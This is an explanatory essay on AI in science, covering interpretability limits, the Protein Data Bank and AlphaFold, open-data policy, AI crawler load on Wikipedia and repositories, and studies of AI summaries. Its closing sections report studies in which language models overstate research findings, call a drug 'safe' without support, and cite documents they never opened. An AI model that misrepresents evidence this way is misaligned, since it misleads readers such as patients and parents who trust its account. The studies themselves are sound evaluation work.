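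Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. The company chose 11 of 2,478 possible measurements using data from 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. Given one random patient and one random healthy person, the classifier would rate the patient as more likely to have the disease 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar classifiers based on chemical marks or on the cells the DNA came from would do so about 55% of the time.

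With only 25 people, the plausible range for that 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The low end is barely better than guessing, and the range overlaps with those of the rival classifiers. Goodfire did not test the idea in a laboratory. Its research post calls the work an early proof of concept, but its *Life Sciences* page advertises it as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model.

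### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Goodfire also warns in its research post that its method shows what the model's predictions depend on, which may not be the biology of the disease. For instance, an explanation that the model relies on fragment length would be correct whether fragment length reflects dying brain cells or a difference in how two groups of blood samples were stored.

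This gap is easiest to see where the right answer is already known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict orbits well, because he had found that they are ellipses, but Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned that law too.

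To find out, they trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, then looked for a formula that described its predictions. They used symbolic regression, which *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025) defines as a search through mathematical expressions. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a given formula, while symbolic regression also looks for the formula itself. Given the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), a program might try *y* = *x* + 2 and *y* = 3*x* − 2 before finding that *y* = *x*² fits all three. Programs usually also penalise long formulas, because a formula that is complicated enough can fit almost anything.

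Under Newton's law, the gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, which leaves out the distance between the planet and its sun. The same search recovered Newton's law in every sample when the researchers applied it to a second model, which they had given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method was not the problem.

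Each of the five formulas may fairly summarize how the model behaved on its sample, but none describes gravity. A researcher who had only one sample and did not know Newton's law might have mistaken its formula for a discovery. Comparing the formulas from different samples reveals the problem because they disagree, and researchers can look for such disagreement in fields where nobody knows the answer.

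Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the model was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started training without information about which bins were next to each other. It never formed an accurate map of space, so it could not calculate distances reliably. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newton's forces.

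A network can learn the right law under the right conditions, and what researchers find inside it depends partly on how they built it. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. They restricted the model's memory because, in Newton's physics, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions if the time steps are short. Researchers studying an unexplained disease would have no known law to guide such choices.

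Symbolic regression can also work directly from measurements, without a trained model. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, build up a law from smaller formulas that each have a physical meaning, because a single search often returns a long, meaningless one. Their program recovered a known result by retracing the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravity. They also claim a new result about how the aerodynamic properties of different aircraft scale. Engineers could test that formula in a wind tunnel on an aircraft that was not in the data. Working without a trained model removes the risk of mistaking the model's quirks for physics, though a formula that fits the data may still not describe the cause.

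Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, found the same gap in biology. He studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity from some 30 million human cells. His sparse autoencoders produced 82,525 features for Geneformer, and about half matched entries in databases of known biology. Geneformer's predictions also depended on the features. When he switched off 50 well-labelled features one at a time, the typical effect was more than twice as large for the genes named in the feature's label as for other genes.

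By the usual standards, that is a successful explanation of the model. Kendiukhov then asked whether the features also captured which genes control which others. He used existing laboratory data in which researchers had turned down genes one at a time, including 48 that make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the model had learned which genes a factor controls, turning down that factor should mainly affect the features linked to those genes. This happened for only three of the 48. When Kendiukhov retrained the autoencoder on cells from several tissues, the number rose only to five, so he concluded that the limitation lies in the model rather than the autoencoder.

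A different tool might find more, but the result makes sense given what such models learn from. Two genes may be active in the same cells because one controls the other, or because a third gene controls both, and a model can predict their activity equally well in either case. To tell which is true, someone has to turn one of the genes down and see whether the other changes.

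## Open data from the Protein Data Bank to the Genesis Mission

A model of proteins has to learn from measurements that people have taken, unlike AlphaZero, which made its own training data by playing chess against itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Its founders wanted biologists to be able to look up one another's results, long before anyone thought of training a neural network on them. The rules that made the archive dependable for people also made it useful for software, and several governments now hope to do something similar in other sciences.

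### How the archive works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers can find the shape by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and working out the position of each atom from how the X-rays scatter.

Depositing a structure in the Protein Data Bank takes time and may help a rival, so researchers may not do it voluntarily. Most journals will not publish a structure until researchers have deposited it, and funders typically require the same, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, an account by the archive's American branch. Other branches serve Europe, Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Anyone can download the released structures for free.

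The branches share one file format, whose dictionary defines more than 4,400 kinds of information. In simplified form, the first atom in the file for ubiquitin, a small human protein, looks like this:

```
ATOM 1 N MET A 1 27.340 24.430 2.614
```

Atom 1 is a nitrogen atom in methionine, the first amino acid of chain A. The last three numbers give its position in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). According to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, a program can read the file without any knowledge of biology. But hardly anyone could picture a protein from thousands of such lines, so the branches also offer web pages with three-dimensional viewers. The European branch recently redesigned its pages after asking users what they wanted, and people can now view their own measurements alongside a structure, according to *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue*.

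The archive also pays people to check submissions. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access* reports 17 professional curators worldwide, who look for gaps and contradictions at every stage from making the protein to the final model. Software does much of the routine work, but curators still inspect difficult cases by hand, especially those with small molecules attached to the protein, and sometimes question the depositor. The archive received 11,641 structures in 2016, about 685 per curator, or three every working day. The mathematicians who sorted through OpenAI's manuscripts had no such staff.

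Depositors have to do some checking too. When a researcher uploads a structure, software tests her model against her data and against what chemists know about the distances and angles between atoms, then produces a preliminary validation report. She must accept this report before a curator will take the structure on, and she can correct her files first. After the curator finishes, the researcher receives an official report to send to a journal with her manuscript, according to *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*. *Acta Crystallographica Section D*, a specialist journal, began to require such reports in 2010. The archive wrote to other leading journals that year asking them to do the same, according to *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2013).

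### How AlphaFold learned from it

To train AlphaFold, DeepMind needed many examples of a protein's sequence paired with its shape. The Protein Data Bank held well over 100,000 structures by then, all in a consistent form and free to use without permission. Training adjusted the network to reduce the difference between the shape it predicted from a sequence and the measured shape.

AlphaFold also drew on public catalogues of protein sequences such as UniProt. Two amino acids that tend to change together across related proteins from different species are probably close together in the folded shape. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, credit these open resources and decades of earlier research.

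Experimenters also made a fair test possible. In a regular international contest, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on it, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The Protein Data Bank had been available to everyone for decades, but DeepMind also needed new methods and a great deal of computing to produce AlphaFold. Without the archive, though, a company would have had to pay for half a century of laboratory work or buy the results from the people who had done it.

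### Reading a prediction

DeepMind publishes its predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute in the AlphaFold Database. A predicted protein looks just as solid on the screen as a measured one, so the database colours each amino acid by how confident AlphaFold is about it. *Fold or flop* gives the four bands:

| Score | Confidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Very high | Dark blue |
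| 0.7 to 0.9 | High | Cyan |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Low | Yellow |
| Below 0.5 | Very low | Orange |

(The website shows the same scores out of 100.)

The score estimates another quantity, which researchers can calculate only if they know the true shape. They list the distances between an amino acid's atoms and nearby atoms, find the fraction that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four fractions. If there are 20 distances and the prediction gets 17, 19, 20 and 20 of them right at the four limits, the fractions are 0.85, 0.95, 1 and 1, which average 0.95. If it gets only 2, 4, 8 and 14 right, the average is 0.35.

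For a new protein, nobody knows the true distances. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that one part of the network learned during training to estimate the average by comparing predictions with crystal structures, and that this part now scores new predictions. The confidence score is therefore a second prediction by the same network. It is useful, but unlike the archive's validation report, it is not an independent check.

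In an invented protein of 250 amino acids, the first 120 score about 0.95, the next 40 about 0.35, and the remaining 90 about 0.95. On the screen, two compact dark blue shapes lie side by side with a loose orange loop between them.

A biologist can use the first blue region as a guide to the local shape. If it contains a pocket, she can see which amino acids line it and change one of them in the laboratory to test whether the protein still works. She should ignore the path of the orange loop, because AlphaFold has to give those atoms positions even when its confidence in them is low. The low score may mean that AlphaFold failed, or that this stretch of the protein has no fixed shape, and she would need an experiment to tell which.

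She could still wrongly conclude that the two blue regions touch. They appear to, and both have excellent scores, but the scores only concern each amino acid's immediate surroundings. To see how reliable the predicted arrangement of the regions is likely to be, she has to open a separate chart, the predicted aligned error plot. For every pair of amino acids, it estimates how far out of place one would be if she aligned the predicted and true structures at the other. If the estimated errors between the two regions are large, the apparent contact is unreliable.

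Even a high-confidence AlphaFold prediction shows only one shape, whereas many proteins change shape as they work. Because the data are open, other researchers can test predictions against experiments. *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* describes matching 3,085 predictions with measured structures and with separate laboratory measurements of the same proteins. This was possible because the databases used the same identifiers.

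### Size, use and upkeep

The AlphaFold Database holds more than 200 million predictions. Bertoni and colleagues report that by November 2025 its website had attracted over 4.5 million users, and people had downloaded more than 18,000 archives that each cover an organism's proteins. These counts don't measure how many users read the scores correctly. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, biologists had structural information on 48% of the amino acids in human proteins before AlphaFold and 76% afterwards. The number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29.

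The predictions also go out of date. DeepMind made them from the sequences in UniProt in April 2021, and curators have since corrected some of those sequences. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of 20,504 human entries, about 3%, conflicted with UniProt's June 2025 release. Readers could not have spotted these conflicts from the confidence colours, because AlphaFold can give a high confidence score to a structure predicted from the wrong sequence.

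Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that the database had fallen several years behind, and in November 2025 they updated it to match the June release. They also redesigned the pages for experts and non-experts, and added data on the related sequences used for each prediction. Programmers had until June 2026 to switch to a new interface before the old one closed.

### AlphaFold 3 and private data

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, were less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. It predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, so it has commercial value. The companies described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Other scientists could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions and the choice of molecules, and barred commercial use.

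More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, arguing that nobody could properly test or build on the work. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but its editors defended the exception as a way to bring corporate research into journals at all. DeepMind released the code six months later, in November 2024. Academics could apply for the weights, the numbers the network had learned, but only for non-commercial work. The terms also prohibited using AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a competing model.

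Other groups had already begun to build their own versions of AlphaFold 3, including Chai-1, from an American start-up, and Boltz-1, from MIT researchers who put no restriction on commercial use. The OpenFold consortium followed with a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. These groups could work from the published description of AlphaFold 3's method and from structures in the Protein Data Bank, the most important training data. Because those structures were public, DeepMind's restrictions delayed outsiders by months but did not stop them.

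That protection weakens as companies train on their own data. Drug companies have many unpublished structures of proteins bound to candidate drugs. In 2025 several of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, agreed to use such structures to improve OpenFold3 through a system that keeps each company's files private. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 and published impressive results but not the method, and outsiders can't rebuild a model if they have neither its design nor its data.

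Companies have a reasonable case for keeping their data and models secret. A company may be unwilling to spend millions on measuring structures if competitors can download them the next day, and a better drug helps patients whether or not anyone else can inspect the model. But the companies also benefit from the Protein Data Bank, which exists because earlier researchers had to share. Its rules cover only structures that people publish, so a company can learn from the archive for free and contribute nothing if it doesn't publish its own.

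### What the FAIR principles ask for

Most public programmes describe good data with the acronym FAIR, for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Mark Wilkinson and colleagues set out the principles in 2016, with particular emphasis on helping machines find and use data automatically. They say much less about what a person needs in order to make sense of the data:

| Principle | What it requires | What a person may still lack |
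|---|---|---|
| Findable | A permanent identifier and a searchable description | A way to tell which results deserve her time |
| Accessible | A standard way for software to retrieve the data, with a login if necessary | Permission to log in |
| Interoperable | Shared formats and vocabularies | An explanation of what the terms mean |
| Reusable | A clear licence, a detailed description and a record of provenance | Grounds for believing the result |

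A confidential dataset can count as accessible under the FAIR principles if its description includes instructions for requesting access. The principles also don't require anyone to check that the data are right, although the Protein Data Bank does this with curators and validation reports. An AlphaFold entry would be just as FAIR without the colours that mark confidence levels, but a reader would be far more likely to trust a loop now marked orange for very low confidence.

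The principles address a real problem, because if software can't find a dataset or open the file, the person using the software can't either. AlphaFold's colours also depend on machine-readable scores. But an institution could satisfy every principle and still leave human readers without an explanation, so it has to plan and pay for explanations separately.

Even the machine-readable part depends on staff. Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, observes that neuroscientists have widely adopted common file formats where software checks the files and archives reward their use, but adoption stalls where nobody pays for curation and support. He would like AI systems to do more of this work, such as translating between formats and flagging missing provenance. That could free curators for harder cases, though someone would have to check the translations.

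Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025), submitted to a US Senate initiative, argues that collections of data are institutions that help determine what scientists can know. The research institute wants public money for provenance standards and for ways to audit and dispute AI-generated claims, and it warns that scientists may become dependent on proprietary platforms.

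### The Genesis Mission

The largest test of these ideas is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific data and supercomputers with AI agents meant to test hypotheses and automate research.

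The order gives the department 120 days to choose a first set of data and models and to plan for their metadata and provenance. It allows for open, federal and proprietary data, but does not require anyone to publish any of it. Most of its rules on access concern security. Outside users must pass vetting and follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The department must protect trade secrets and settle who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments.

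Some of these limits are unavoidable, because the department's laboratories also work on nuclear weapons. But the order has no separate rules for data that pose no such risk. The Protein Data Bank's founders started with a public archive and asked researchers to add to it. The order instead starts with a secure platform and rules about who may use it.

The Department of Energy's *Data Management* asks research teams to prepare a plan for managing and sharing data, and to record provenance from the start so that both people and machines can use the results. Further guidance from the department recommends depositing data in established archives, and says that machine-readable publication will bring researchers citations and supply more material for training AI. It also allows researchers to protect data instead of sharing them.

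Researchers outside the national laboratories mostly get access to the Genesis Mission platform by winning an award or becoming partners. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department showed a recorded demonstration in July 2026 and announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions. Award winners can use the platform's models, agents and supercomputers, and partners can sign in with their institution's account. By November the department had started 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), so fewer than 6% of proposals had succeeded. Teams usually own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

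In October the department put guidance and workflows for AI coding tools on GitLab, where anyone can download them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). It has also funded work that resembles the early Protein Data Bank. Researchers at the University of California San Diego plan to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on it, ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports. If they let other researchers download the new structures, rival groups could check those models or build better ones, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

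The department is also learning how much work curation takes. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that putting data on a website does not make them ready for AI, and that teams have prepared hundreds of datasets but still have a huge amount to do (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*). Both houses of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. If money runs short, curation could easily suffer, because a clean dataset is less impressive to demonstrate than a new model.

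The order calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships to train people to use AI in science. In January the Department of Energy (2026) asked the public for advice on building this workforce. According to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the platform will keep people in control and make research in priority fields 10 to 100 times faster. These aims may conflict, because a scientist who used to review one analysis a day can't review 100 with the same care. The order doesn't require anyone to measure how well people understand the results, though the department's annual report to the president must cover scientific advances, publications, partnerships and student participation.

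### A public scientific model

The Genesis Mission also includes a model that outside researchers will be able to run themselves. In July 2026 the department and Arcee AI (2026), an American company, announced Genesis-Science-1, which is meant to carry out long computing tasks such as updating old scientific software or managing a series of simulations. Arcee will train the model and find the computing power. Scientists at the national laboratories will choose realistic tasks, supply data and judge the results.

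The plan includes several safeguards that critics of research agents have asked for. The system will record the prompts, code changes, data and conclusions from each run so that other researchers can inspect them. People must approve decisions about safety, security, publication and resource use. Experts will also judge whether the evidence for a result is complete, which a program that only compares numbers could not do.

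Arcee and the department plan to release the model's weights. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, an institution with the weights can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to a specialised field and keep the same version for years. A researcher could therefore repeat an old analysis even after a company withdrew its commercial models. The laboratory cautions that institutions would still need their own permissions, tests and audit logs.

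Releasing a model's weights falls short of open science, however. Public weights don't make a trained network easier to interpret, and a researcher investigating an error might also need the training data. The department will review its materials for release before they enter the program, which should keep out secrets, but passing that review does not mean the materials will be published.

The model is also only partly under public control. The national laboratories supply reviewed material and validate the results, but a private company, Arcee, curates the training data and builds the model. Universities, companies and non-profit organisations can apply through a public portal to contribute data and tests, which lets them influence what the model learns but not decide how Arcee trains it.

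### Britain and the European Union

The British government published its AI for Science Strategy in the same month as Trump's order, with up to £137 million in support. It groups its plans under data, computing, and people and culture, and it puts more weight on training researchers who understand both AI and a scientific field. A strategy can't bind scientists the way a grant condition can, so the rules on openness come mainly from funders. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, requires the research articles it pays for to be free to read as soon as they are published and to state how readers can get the underlying data. Authors can meet the data requirement by explaining why the data are unavailable, and the policy does not require a log of what an AI agent did.

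Britain's closest equivalent to the Protein Data Bank is OpenBind, a project at the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility near Oxford. Its researchers are measuring how potential drug molecules attach to proteins and intend to release the results openly. Drug companies tend to keep this kind of data private. Medical records need tighter rules. Approved researchers usually analyse them inside secure systems and can take away only the results. This protects patients but makes it harder for an outsider to check a finding.

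The European Union launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, its main research programme. RAISE is a virtual institute with no single archive or platform of its own. It will coordinate data, computing and training, including doctoral networks. Horizon Europe already requires grant recipients to publish their papers openly, write a data management plan and follow the FAIR principles. Their data must be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which allows exceptions for privacy, security and commercial interests.

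The European Commission's non-binding guidelines ask researchers to say which generative AI tools they have used substantially and to take responsibility for the results. Horizon Europe can exclude applicants from outside the EU when a project affects the EU's security or strategic interests. For most projects, though, a team that wants to keep its data closed has to give a reason, which is the reverse of the Genesis order's default.

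## Wikipedia, open repositories and AI answers

The Protein Data Bank prepares its files for software as well as for people. Wikipedia's volunteers write for people, but much of its traffic now comes from software. AI companies use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to gather training data and answer chatbot users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, pays for the servers that handle these requests. Some people who would once have opened an article now read an AI answer instead, which may overstate the research behind it.

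### What crawlers do to Wikipedia and repositories

Wikimedia's sites get about 25 billion page views a month, according to slides that Wikimedia staff showed to internet engineers. Most human visits take few resources to serve, because people tend to want the same articles at the same time and data centres around the world keep copies of popular pages close to readers. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, and those usually have to come from a main data centre.

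Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), three of the foundation's staff, report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots cause at least 65% of this expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. On those figures, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need a main data centre. The staff identified the bots because most of this traffic did not run JavaScript, the code in web pages, as an ordinary browser would.

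Bandwidth used for images and video also grew by 50% in just over a year from January 2024. The main cause was programs that collect pictures for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million freely licensed files. This extra traffic leaves less room for surges in human demand. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many readers also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour.

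Human traffic to Wikipedia fell as bot traffic grew. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It had recently improved its methods for detecting bots that imitate people, and found that some apparent readers from earlier in 2025 were bots. The foundation blamed AI answers and social media for the decline, though page views alone can't show how much each contributed. It worries about losing visitors because some of them become editors or donors.

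Smaller archives have less capacity to spare. Many universities run open repositories of papers and theses that anyone can read for free. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) describes a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR). Of the 66 repositories that replied, more than 90% had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. The bots slowed some sites and took others offline. Repositories with bot trouble had more reason to reply, so the share among all repositories may be lower. But NISO's *AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025) reports similar results from a survey of galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Traffic had risen at 39 of 43 institutions, and 27 of those 39 had traced the rise to AI bots.

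### Defences that also shut people out

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers can ignore it, and GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, the report on the museum survey, calls it ineffective at preventing overload. Websites therefore need defences that work even when crawlers ignore robots.txt.

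A rate limit caps how many pages a visitor can request in a given time. Websites usually recognise visitors by their internet address, so a limit can miss heavy crawlers and block ordinary readers. Suppose a repository allows each address 60 pages a minute. A crawler that spreads its requests over 10,000 addresses can fetch 600,000 pages a minute without exceeding the limit. But if a university's network gives everyone on campus the same address, a class of 100 students who each open one page in the same minute will exceed it.

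Museums and libraries also block visitors by IP address, by country or by the name a program gives itself. Some of these measures work, but few institutions expect them to last, because many bots disguise where they come from. Blocking a country also blocks its human readers. Repositories have sometimes blocked scholarly search services by mistake, according to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* points out that people mostly find a repository's papers through such services. A repository that blocks them could therefore keep its site running smoothly and still lose its readers. It would also fall short of the FAIR principles, under which software should be able to find data.

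A browser challenge makes each visitor's browser do a small computation before the page opens. In one common version, the website sends the browser some text. The browser runs the text and a guessed number through a standard scrambling function, and tries new numbers until the result starts with, say, four zeros. Each character of the result can take 16 values, so this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 guesses on average. A laptop does this so quickly that its owner may hardly notice, but a company that has to solve the puzzle for millions of visits pays for a lot of computing. An old phone takes longer, and a browser with JavaScript turned off may never get in. The challenge also stops simple research tools that download pages without a browser, but not a company that is willing to pay.

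Logins identify visitors more reliably, but they also put off casual readers and create a record of what each person reads. Museums and libraries told GLAM-E Lab that they were reluctant to require logins. The equivalent for software is an API key, which works like a password. Anomie, a Wikipedia contributor, objected that keys do not work sensibly for open-source tools. Anyone can read these tools' code, so a key inside it would not stay secret.

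COAR (2025) announced a task force on how repositories could protect themselves while staying open. It has since published a website describing the available defences and how well they work. Its main conclusion is that there is "no silver bullet", according to CNI's *Dealing with AI Bots*.

### Separate channels for machines

Wikimedia would rather have companies download its content in bulk than request millions of separate pages, so it publishes dumps, which are large files containing the text of all the articles. It also sells Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that gives heavy users faster and more convenient access. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the companies using it.

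These channels did not cover everything. A contributor who signs as HaeB, replying to Mueller and colleagues, pointed out that Commons had offered no public dump of its media files for over a decade, and Enterprise did not appear to sell one either. Companies therefore had no approved way to download the images in bulk, and HaeB thought the foundation was partly to blame for the scraping.

HaeB also defended the right to fork, or copy all of Wikipedia or Commons and run it somewhere else. Spanish-speaking volunteers did this in 2002, partly because they feared Wikipedia would carry advertising. HaeB believes the threat of another fork is a major reason why it still has no adverts. But forking requires downloading a copy, and the foundation's 2025 rules for bots allow two connections at a time to its media server and a total speed of 25 megabits per second. Assuming an average file size of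 4 megabytes, Commons holds 576 terabytes, which would take almost six years to copy at that speed.

Birgit Mueller answered that the foundation would make exceptions to its limits and agreed that dumps could help volunteers and researchers. She doubted that they would satisfy AI companies, which want one tool that works on every website. Bot operators were already scraping material they could have taken from a dump or bought through Enterprise. This suggests that a separate channel will relieve the servers only if the foundation also limits scraping of the ordinary website. The foundation's draft plan for 2025–26 aimed to cut scrapers' requests by 20% and their bandwidth by 30%, to keep more capacity for people.

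Licences help less. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text, even for profit, if they credit it and share their adapted versions on the same terms. Mueller and colleagues complain that much of the new use doesn't give enough credit, and that proper credit would bring in new readers and volunteers. Whether a company must credit the text it trains a model on depends partly on copyright law, and courts are still working that out. A licence also covers the content, not the servers, so a crawler could comply fully and still take the site offline.

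### How a summary loses the scope of a finding

An AI summary of research may make a broader claim than the researchers did. In one medical trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of the drug dulaglutide once a week. Over 26 weeks, their blood sugar control improved more than that of patients who took a placebo. Some of the patients were also taking metformin or insulin. The drug had no effect on body mass index.

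A summary by LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. It left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week timeframe. A parent who reads this might think that the drug works better than metformin, which the trial did not test, or that it keeps working for years. The parent would also read that the drug is safe, although the original conclusion does not mention safety.

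A summary can keep a finding's scope and still be easy to read: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It did not affect their body mass index." The summary leaves out the doses and the other medicines, but a reader can see what the researchers compared and for how long.

The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models from 2023 to early 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three signs that a conclusion had become broader. A summary might describe a whole category of people instead of the people in the study, replace the past tense with the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

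They also varied the request. One version simply asked for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The results for 100 medical abstracts show how many texts contained at least one of the three signs:

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
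| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Every model in the table except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. They also found that several newer models generalised more than older ones, perhaps because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident answers.

They describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The table shows generalised conclusions in 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts, a rate about four and a half times as high. Their comparison with human writers also uses odds, which for the 100 full articles were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. Experts write that digest for other experts,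 so a university press office might generalise more often.

The method is also fairly crude. It counts a change from "was" to "is" as much as leaving out the dose and the placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether each summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence justified the claim, and a broader claim may turn out to be true. This is a fair test of a summary, but it does not measure how many readers would come away with a false belief.

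One possible explanation is that models overrate sweeping statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified statements about whole categories, more highly than either scientists or lay readers did. Models that don't treat such statements as risky may be less likely to avoid them.

### Tests of newer systems

Many people now ask an AI system to search the web and report on a whole subject, instead of giving it one paper to summarise. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven such systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They define "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion more decisive than the cited sources allow.

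To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had a model pick out each report's main conclusions. One agent then searched the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, while another looked for exceptions and evidence against it. A model acting as judge compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

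On the largest of their four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising science. The two studies set different tasks, but their results still give readers reason to be wary of choosing a system because it did well in an older test.

These percentages may be too high. Two people also scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If that rate held for all such scores, the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from 52% to about 32%, plus any smoothed conclusions the judge missed. The two people often disagreed with each other too, though usually by a single point.

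Part of the explanation is that the systems hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They relied mostly on the short extracts that a search tool returns, which often omit a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both:

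| What the model received | Smoothed conclusions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Smoothed conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked best when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them. With both changes, the reports had more careful conclusions but were 30% to 40% longer. The wording of a question also seems to affect the answer. When someone asked which of two approaches was more promising, the systems tended to choose one and drop the qualifications. A reader may do better to ask under what conditions each approach works.

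### Whether summaries help lay readers

An overconfident summary may still be more useful than a paper readers can't follow. Scientists often write badly for the public, and AI models can produce plain prose in seconds. *From complexity to clarity* compared AI summaries with those scientists had written for a journal's general readers, and found that people understood the simpler AI versions better.

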